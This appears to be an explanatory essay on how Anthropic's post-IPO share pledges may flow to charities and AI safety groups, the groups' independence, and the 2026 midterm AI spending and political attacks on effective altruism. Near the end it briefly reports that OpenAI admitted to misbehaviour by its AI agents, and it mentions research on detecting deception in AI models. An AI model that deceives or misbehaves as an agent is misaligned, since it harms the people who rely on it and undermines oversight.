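| Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | $80 billion | $102 billion |
| Employee pledges | About 242 million | $23 billion | $29 billion |
| Company match | About 558 million | $53 billion | $68 billion |
| Total without the founders | About 1.65 billion | $156 billion | $199 billion |
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $128 billion | $163 billion |

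CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the shares fell to $73.85 during trading on 25 November, eight days before that record. At that price the first three rows would have been worth about $122 billion. The rise in the share price alone therefore added about $78 billion to the value of the commitments in eight days, and a fall could erase it as quickly. A charity that hired staff based on the December figure would be taking a considerable risk.

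Together, the four commitments come to nearly 18 per cent of the company, based on the share count Anthropic used for the fund. This is reasonably close to the roughly 20 per cent of its shares that Anthropic says will go to the public good.

The board may also add another 2 per cent of the company to the fund for every 50 per cent that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the offering price. The first such step would come at about $124.50 a share. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, records that the shares reached $125.25 in after-hours trading on 3 December before falling back. Anthropic has not yet explained how it will measure these milestones, and a brief after-hours price may well not count. The extra 2 per cent would be worth more than $40 billion.

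### When charities could receive the money

Early shareholders agreed not to sell for some time after the offering. These restrictions, called lock-ups, end in stages. According to *Anthropic Aktie*, existing shareholders can sell up to 303 million shares from 15 December, up to another 303 million from 5 January, and up to 353 million on each of 19 January and 2 February. The largest release comes after the company reports its first-quarter results for 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until then. The founders must wait up to a year from the offering, although they can move some shares at around the same time as employees.

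Even after the lock-ups end, the money may take years to reach a working charity. Many employees are likely to use donor-advised funds, accounts that accept a gift at once and pay it out to charities later on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. In the United States, someone who gives shares to such an account can usually deduct their full market value from that year's taxable income, within limits, and pays no tax on the gain. The law sets no minimum annual payout for a donor-advised fund, whereas a private foundation must distribute about 5 per cent of its assets each year.

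Suppose that Lena, who joined Anthropic early, pledges 1,000 shares and the company adds 3,000. At $121.04 a share, the 4,000 shares are worth about $484,000. In May 2027 she moves them into her account and takes her tax deduction. She can no longer take the money back, so her gift is more binding than the founders' pledges. But if she spends three years deciding between malaria nets and AI safety, no charity gets anything until 2030, although her gift appears in every estimate of Anthropic's generosity from the day she pledged it.

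Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects people in AI to give faster than earlier donors because they can already see the technology's effects. His business would benefit from such gifts, but someone who thinks AI may become dangerous within a few years has a strong reason not to wait. Callahan, however, has observed that very rich people in general tend to give modestly at first because they are busy.

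The prospect of the money has already affected how some people give. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the detection work at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, argued to other effective altruists that if donations were about to rise sharply, a dollar given before the rise would do more good than one given after. Suppose a field receives $100 million this year and will receive $500 million next year. If the good a dollar does is inversely proportional to the field's funding that year, a dollar given now does five times as much good as one given next year. The argument fails if the donations never arrive. In 2022 many groups planned around grants promised by Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which collapsed with his exchange. Money from Anthropic should be safer because, as Transformer noted, the company has a real product and real revenue. Kaufman said that even if the AI industry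 collapsed, recipients would not have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares, whereas some Future Fund recipients had to return their grants.

### The donors already in the field

Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. AI safety has been a modest part of this. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, according to an outside count of its published grants. Early in 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round of applications, so its AI safety spending has presumably grown.

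Jaan Tallinn reported funding about $51 million of grants in 2024, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and most of it related to existential risk. At the offering price, his stake in Anthropic could fund grants at that rate for about 300 years, but he too has to wait for the lock-up to end before selling shares.

Even a small part of the employees' giving would be large compared with these sums. Their pledges and the match were worth about $97 billion at the December price. If they directed 1 per cent of it to AI safety, the field would receive almost $1 billion, about 19 times Tallinn's grants for 2024. Ten per cent would be more than Coefficient Giving has given to all causes in its history. One reason to doubt that the share will be high is that the field's few hundred organisations have limited staff and could not quickly put $10 billion to good use.

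Anthropic's own recent gifts suggest that the money could go to causes far from AI safety. The company has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at non-profits to help the organisations use AI, and $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco. The first $500,000 of the San Francisco money went to a food bank, two groups that help homeless people, and a firefighters' toy programme. These are good causes, but none of them reduces the risk of losing control of AI. The company's giving is not a reliable guide to what its employees will fund, because the company also has to consider its neighbours and its public image.

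The OpenAI Foundation differs from other donors because it controls the company whose shares it owns. Its 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and investors have since paid considerably more for OpenAI's shares. At the restructuring, the foundation announced a plan to spend $25 billion on health and "AI resilience", meaning practical protection against harm from AI, but gave no firm timetable. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 American non-profits, mainly for community work, education about AI and economic opportunity. As with Anthropic, its early grants to local charities are easier to trace than any grants to groups that might assess the company.

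If the foundation does spend heavily on AI resilience, its grantees will find it awkward to criticise OpenAI. The foundation's directors oversee both its grants and OpenAI's safety, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. A group that criticised OpenAI's release of a model would be criticising decisions made by the people who approve its funding. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, choose individually where to give, so one of them could fund a critic that another disliked without needing the company's approval.

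### Who advises the new donors

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them made all the pledges, they would have an average of about $36 million each to give away at the December price, including the match. A few early employees will have far more, and most others far less. Few of these donors have run a foundation, and most still have demanding jobs, so whoever advises them could have a lot of influence.

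In November 2025, Coefficient Giving set up funds for particular causes, including AI safety, that other donors can join. The staff of a pooled fund choose its grants, so donors don't have to learn which groups do good work. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and has already raised over $300 million for global health from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project also advise donors on large gifts to AI safety.

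Charities have noticed that philanthropic advisers may decide where the money goes. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that he had got to know a couple of Anthropic employees but that his relationships with advisers might matter more. He said that people known to be on the verge of becoming billionaires will soon have others "knocking down their door", so his group has been trying to approach them gently.

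This arrangement could reproduce a weakness that Coefficient Giving has identified in itself. In October 2025 it wrote that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked new donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". If many new donors all join its fund, they will add money to the field but hardly any new judgement. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said there is plenty of room for other organisations and that he does not expect his own to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. Whether he is right depends mostly on how many donors are willing to choose grants themselves.

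A large part of the money may go outside AI to GiveWell's recommended charities, which supply malaria medicine, bed nets, vitamins and vaccines. Coefficient Giving increased its GiveWell commitment to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected more funding for such work. Amodei's first known connection with the movement was through GiveWell, and donors who want measurable results will find them much more easily in malaria prevention than in AI safety. Animal charities also expect to gain.

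### Groups that may be left out

According to Transformer, PauseAI, MIRI and David Krueger's group Evitable are unlikely to receive much money. PauseAI and MIRI want companies like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models, which would reduce the value of potential donors' shares. The groups best placed to benefit are those that test models, do alignment research or write practical rules, because their work helps a careful company keep building models. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has argued for this approach in general terms. He wants companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that "don't slow them down".

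Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has gone further and accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her suspicion is understandable, since Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. That removes the chance of private gain, although the non-profit would still have less to give if Anthropic's shares fell. A more ordinary explanation is that grantmakers who think protests don't work won't pay for them, regardless of who owns Anthropic shares. A refusal to fund PauseAI fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence for either.

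The employees' views may vary more than these predictions imply. Some Anthropic researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, though their employer did not. One of them could give to PauseAI anonymously through a donor-advised fund, since most of these funds allow it. Such gifts are more likely to come from individuals than from a pooled fund, whose staff have to defend their choices to many donors.

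Donors can change the balance of a field without changing any organisation's views. Suppose ten groups each spend $1 million a year, five on campaigning for a pause and five on testing models. New donors then give each testing group another $3 million a year and the campaigners nothing. Testing's share of the field's spending rises from half to 80 per cent, or $20 million of $25 million. No group has changed its opinions or accepted money with conditions attached, but young researchers will find many more jobs in testing, and a politician who asks the field for advice will mostly meet testers. Rules about conflicts of interest cannot prevent this, because no individual gift is improper.

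### Whether the groups can stay independent

Anthropic's scaling policy recommends outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has acknowledged on LessWrong that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no shares in Anthropic can therefore still depend on donations from people with large shareholdings in the company.

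METR told Transformer that it does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it has been stricter than this. It has turned down gifts to protect its impartiality and its reputation for impartiality. Refusing this money is a sacrifice, because METR competes for staff with companies that pay in shares. The refusal also makes METR's reports more credible now that it has researchers working inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

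Other organisations have different rules. Encode refuses money from companies and frontier lab executives but accepts it from ordinary employees. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism takes nothing from frontier AI companies and does not currently accept personal gifts from their staff. Epoch AI, which tracks the capabilities of AI systems and runs some of the field's best-known benchmarks, accepts money from large labs. Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, the research group FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from lab employees. The lack of a policy matters less for MIRI, which is unlikely to be offered much, than for a group whose work the labs like. But without a published policy, donors and journalists cannot tell whether an organisation refuses such gifts or has never had to decide.

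It is hard to find anyone outside this network, and Transformer is an example. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, and Longview Philanthropy has donated to its publisher, Tarbell. Transformer disclosed both facts in the article, which discussed how much new money the two organisations might attract.

A ban on direct gifts is also hard to enforce. If Lena gives $1 million to a pooled fund that later makes a grant to a testing group, the group has received money that began as Anthropic shares. The group may not know this, and Lena may not have asked for the grant. The group has some protection, because Lena cannot threaten to withdraw a gift whose destination she did not choose. But the fund's managers can still withdraw the grant, and they have to keep donors like Lena happy. An organisation that applied the ban strictly would have to ask its funders where their money came from, and some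 of them could not easily find out.

Having many donors also gives a reviewer some protection. If Anthropic paid a reviewer $5 million a year, one executive could end the arrangement after a harsh report. If a hundred employees each gave $50,000, a report would have to offend most of them to do the same damage. But these hundred people have the same employer, many of the same friends and perhaps the same adviser. Their wealth also depends on the same share price, so a reviewer that found a fault serious enough to halve it would also halve the value of any gifts its donors had not yet made. Donors could reduce this problem by selling their shares soon after the lock-up and promising several years of support in advance.

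Even a group that resists all pressure may lose credibility. An effective altruist quoted by Transformer warned that it would be easy to portray such organisations as "a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". Given OpenAI's subpoenas, a group that depends on money from Anthropic shares should expect any rival company it criticises to bring up that funding.

The best defence of the donors comes from Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism. He told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic's staff spending their money on improving their own industry, because they know it better than anyone. Kat Rosqueta of the University of Pennsylvania's Center for High Impact Philanthropy said that someone who has worked very hard in one area of technology has usually had little time to understand the problems of other communities. An engineer who builds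 AI models may judge a project in rural Kenya poorly but know whether a safety experiment is worth running. Few other rich people can make that judgement, and governments have been slow to fund this work, so much of it may not happen if the engineers don't fund it.

This defence is persuasive for research. If an Anthropic employee pays for better ways to detect deception in AI models, other scientists can check the results, and a biased choice of project does limited harm. The defence is much weaker for inspection, whose value depends on an outsider's willingness to say things the company would dislike. Wenar, who also sees this difference, warned that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and thought that companies would struggle to resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability. A levy on every frontier lab, paid into a fund that none of them controlled,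 would come closer to providing that accountability than voluntary donations would.

Most of the money cannot be transferred before spring 2027, so there is still time to record what these organisations think of Anthropic before they receive it. Epoch AI's benchmark reports, METR's findings and the Center for AI Safety's public positions all carry dates. If a group's criticism softens soon after a large gift, outsiders can compare its work from before and after the gift with the work of groups that took no money.

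## Political spending and the campaign against effective altruism

Anthropic has promised not to use the shares in its Public Benefit Fund for political donations, but before announcing the fund it had given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had become one of the largest donors to a network that wants lighter rules.

The two sides organised after a fight in Congress. In May 2025 Republicans added a clause to a budget bill that would have stopped American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Ynet, an Israeli news site that summarised a Politico investigation, calls the attempt a turning point. The attempt brought together consumer groups, competition campaigners, technology policy veterans, and engineers who feared AI and had grown rich from it.

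### The two networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces its method to the cryptocurrency industry, which had built up a large fund and used it to punish unfriendly candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties.

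Public First began some months later in order to oppose it. Two former members of Congress lead it, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. It has one super PAC for each party and a non-profit, Public First Action, which received Anthropic's money in two gifts of $20 million, in February and July 2026. Anthropic (2026) listed the group's aims when it announced the first gift:

- make frontier developers publish more about their models and how they manage the risks
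- pass a strong federal law, and keep state laws in force unless Congress adopts better safeguards
- limit exports of AI chips
- regulate the nearest serious dangers, biological weapons and cyberattacks

By July, Anthropic (2026) was arguing that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should be able to check companies' safety claims, impose fines, and eventually slow or block the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe.

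Anthropic barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence any candidate's election. The restriction probably achieves less than it seems to. A group that has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend $20 million on public education would have $10 million left for elections. If a company pays for the education, the group can spend the whole $30 million on elections. Individuals at Anthropic also gave without this restriction. Dario Amodei contributed $1 million of his own money, and some of the company's researchers gave directly to the super PACs.

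### How the candidates fared

The largest contest between the networks was the June primary for a Democratic House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's count, this race accounted for 42 per cent of the two networks' spending on primaries. Leading the Future succeeded in keeping Bores out of Congress, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was not an opponent of the law and had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores finished second.

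Both networks were much less active in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races, and critics of the industry told him that the committees had noticed how much voters disliked AI and data centres. The table's figures come from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

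| Race | Network | Candidate | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked committee | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $259,574 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | Scott Singer (Republican) | $857,426 | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $590,428 | Lost |
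| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $274,485 | Won |

Leading the Future has a better overall record than Public First. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, at least 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress (85 per cent) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59 per cent). But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. A network that backs 40 candidates who each already have a 95 per cent chance of winning can expect 38 victories even if its spending has no effect.

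Public First's results mostly followed party lines. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists four Democrats who won with the network's backing, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. It also lists four Republicans the network backed who lost, with Ricketts as the exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Since the same organisation supported both groups in the same year, party probably explains more of the difference than Public First's money does.

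It is unclear how much voters cared about AI itself. In an exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* notes that more people named the cost of living, corruption, immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. The centre would benefit from claiming that voters had endorsed its cause, so its caution is believable. Voters opposed data centres in 44 of the 45 local ballots with complete counts, but campaigners there talked mainly about noise, electricity bills and the environment.

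The amounts spent are uncertain. Public First claims to have spent more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Gage, using a tracker of federal filings, reports $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for its opponents, including committees that received money from teachers' unions. Gage's figures are lower, presumably because they leave out state races and general advertising. Supporters of regulation spent more by either count.

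Neither network can easily get what it wants from the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats 56 seats. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House. These thresholds help Leading the Future block strict federal rules, but its own plan for a national standard also needs 60 votes. If Congress passes nothing, state laws like the RAISE Act remain, which is closer to Public First's position.

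Candidates do not always support the policies of the groups that back them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he later endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What the spending cost its donors

Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future another $25 million but dropped the plan after the Bores race, when many OpenAI employees objected. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

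Brockman's decision is better evidence of influence on a founder's money than a speech or a signature, because he cancelled a planned gift after it met opposition. But the influence came from his own staff, and bad publicity alone may have been reason enough. He also remained involved in politics. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the couple's political spending over the cycle at $50 million, mainly for Republican campaigns.

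Accepting Anthropic's help closely associates the advocates with an unpopular industry. In mid-November, McHugh's *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* reported that large AI safety donors, many of them effective altruists, were urging Carson to stand in 2028. Politico's polling found that Americans hardly distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies, and that more of them think Amodei is a Republican than a Democrat. A candidate with Anthropic's support could therefore inherit the public's dislike of AI companies without getting credit for the company's views on regulation.

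### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that by September 2026 he had extended the charge of regulatory capture to groups linked to effective altruism, which he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

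The argument is that warnings of catastrophe lead voters and politicians to demand rules. On this account, the rules require tests, security and paperwork that cost nearly as much for a small company as for a large one, so small companies give up or never start, and the large ones face less competition. This can happen without anyone lying. The economist Bruce Yandle explained a similar alliance in 1983 with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them on principle, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut. Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, with safety advocates as the Baptists and chief executives as the bootleggers.

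The laws mainly cover large developers, so the charge is weak where it concerns start-ups. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York adopted the same revenue threshold when it amended the RAISE Act. Amodei made the same argument about start-ups in reply to Sacks, and added that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them and would gain nothing by harming them.

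A threshold does not remove the problem for companies just above it. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a start-up that earns $20 million would spend half its revenue on compliance if the law did not exempt it. A company that earns $500 million would spend 2 per cent of its revenue, and one that earns $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent. The smaller of these two covered companies would spend a share a hundred times as large, and it is more likely to be the one catching up.

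Other laws also apply to smaller companies. In its original 2024 form, Colorado's law put duties on businesses, many far smaller than a frontier lab, that use AI to make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Public First supported one of the legislators who wrote it, but helping to elect him does not mean agreeing with every law he has written.

Under its own proposals, Anthropic would also have to submit its most dangerous models to independent evaluation, and a government could fine it or stop a release. A company that wanted only to burden its competitors would be unwise to ask for a rule that could halt its own sales. But a slow and expensive approval process can protect the companies best at getting through it, and Anthropic has had a written safety policy for longer than any of its rivals.

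OpenAI's president helped to pay for the campaign against strict AI rules, even though OpenAI would benefit from such rules if they reliably favoured the biggest AI companies. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that large firms all want regulation and small ones all suffer from it.

The measures in Anthropic's programme that best fit the charge have attracted less attention. In July it called for tighter export controls on chips and for action against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. These measures would mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors and would place few new duties on Anthropic itself. There are serious security arguments for both, but a company that cared only about its market share would also ask for them.

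The charge is wrong about where the alarm came from. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about AI long before Anthropic existed, and MIRI wants to stop companies like Anthropic altogether. The charge is more persuasive about present incentives, because many potential donors to safety groups now own Anthropic shares. By the same definition, it also applies to Leading the Future, whose donors have invested in AI companies or run one, and are spending money to get a national set of rules that suits them.

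### Trump's allies against effective altruism

The campaign against effective altruism began in earnest in mid-September 2026, after Amodei and other AI leaders called for slower development. Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accusing the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to force the military into submission.

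The administration justified its campaign against effective altruism by arguing that caution would let China win the AI race. Forlini adds that officials feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, and that attacking the movement was a way to discredit a much broader anxiety about AI before it led to new laws. The movement's demographics also made it an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left, three-quarters were white, and the average age was about 32.

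Later that month a memo about the movement circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it for Axios, report that it was written by an unnamed Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families and "future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser listed Dario Amodei among the network's builders and called his ties to his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, without directly connecting them to Amodei.

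Some of this is accurate, including the family ties and the career services and fellowships that bring people into AI safety. But Amodei did not found the movement, although he was among the first to sign its pledge. The administration also had other quarrels with Anthropic, which would probably have been a target even without effective altruism. Months before the memo, officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because, one of them told Axios, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president.

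Anthropic does not appear to have answered the memo directly. Curi and Caputo contrast the memo with the Amodeis' earlier denials that they belong to the effective altruism movement, and with Dario Amodei's statements about AI's benefits. Anthropic had distanced itself from the movement before the campaign began, so that distance is not evidence that the campaign worked.

There is little sign that the campaign has reduced the money available to the movement. McHugh reports that in November, the month Anthropic went public, AI safety advocates were telling one another that they were "not capital constrained". The administration did not shun the company either, since Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic and five other firms within days of the Axios report. Effects on hiring would be harder to see, because an employer that avoids candidates with ties to effective altruism has no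 reason to announce it. Some people may also have stopped mentioning the movement in public, which would leave even less of a record.

The campaign does not seem to have reassured the public. In a September Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and Forlini thinks hostility to AI grew after the attacks began. But an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a widely read warning that month, and OpenAI had admitted to more misbehaviour by its agents, so public opinion would probably have moved anyway.

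### The objection from AI ethics

Researchers who study present harms from AI have criticised the safety advocates for much longer, and on different grounds. When the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch, developed the objection.

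Loi and colleagues mainly criticise a calculation of how many lives a project can be expected to save. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and 100 trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. The project then saves 100 million lives on average, far more than any hospital. Because the number of future people is so large, the result hardly depends on how well anyone knows the probability, and no present injustice can outweigh it. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are experts' guesses about unprecedented events, not frequencies from repeated trials, and that the calculation omits rights and dignity only because nobody can put a number on them.

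The paper also argues that the resulting priorities suit AI companies. A company that keeps control of its systems keeps its profits, which would no longer matter if it lost control and everyone died. Meanwhile, it can look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding questions about discrimination, energy use or working conditions. As evidence of the advocates' reach, the paper cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety and a fellowship that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy, but the paper does not identify anything he did differently because of the placement.

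The objection to the calculation is a good one, but most arguments for AI safety do not depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone alive today would mean about 80 million deaths on average. Any such percentage is a guess, but governments also have to guess the chances of nuclear war and new pandemics, and few people think they should therefore ignore those risks.

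In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, using three survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. This is strong evidence about the public's attention, but weaker evidence about legislators, who have time for only a few bills, or donors, who can spend each dollar only once. Whether donations for work on AI risk take money away from present harms also depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never heard of AI risk, their money might well have gone to malaria nets or farm animals rather than to groups like AlgorithmWatch.

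Investors in AI companies paid for a large election campaign, partly to defeat people who wanted rules for frontier models. They would hardly have done so if those rules did not threaten their interests, which makes it harder to argue that worry about extinction is convenient for business. Advocates of the rules also campaigned on present concerns, and Ynet attributes their success to turning a remote fear into everyday issues such as jobs, children's safety and data centres.

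Sacks and AlgorithmWatch both think that a small, rich network has too much influence on policy, that its forecasts are speculative, and that some companies profit from the alarm. The White House memo and Loi and colleagues both criticise putting imaginary future people ahead of living ones. But Sacks believes the alarm produces too much regulation, while AlgorithmWatch believes it helps companies escape the regulation they need. Both could be partly right if legislators passed strict rules for frontier models and neglected discrimination and working conditions, but start-ups would then have little to complain about, because those rules mostly exempt them.

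They also disagree about whose side the movement is on. In September 2025, Loi and colleagues wrote that effective altruism and longtermism fitted well with Silicon Valley's ambitions and with allied political activity, "especially from the current US administration". A year later, that administration was treating effective altruism as an enemy.
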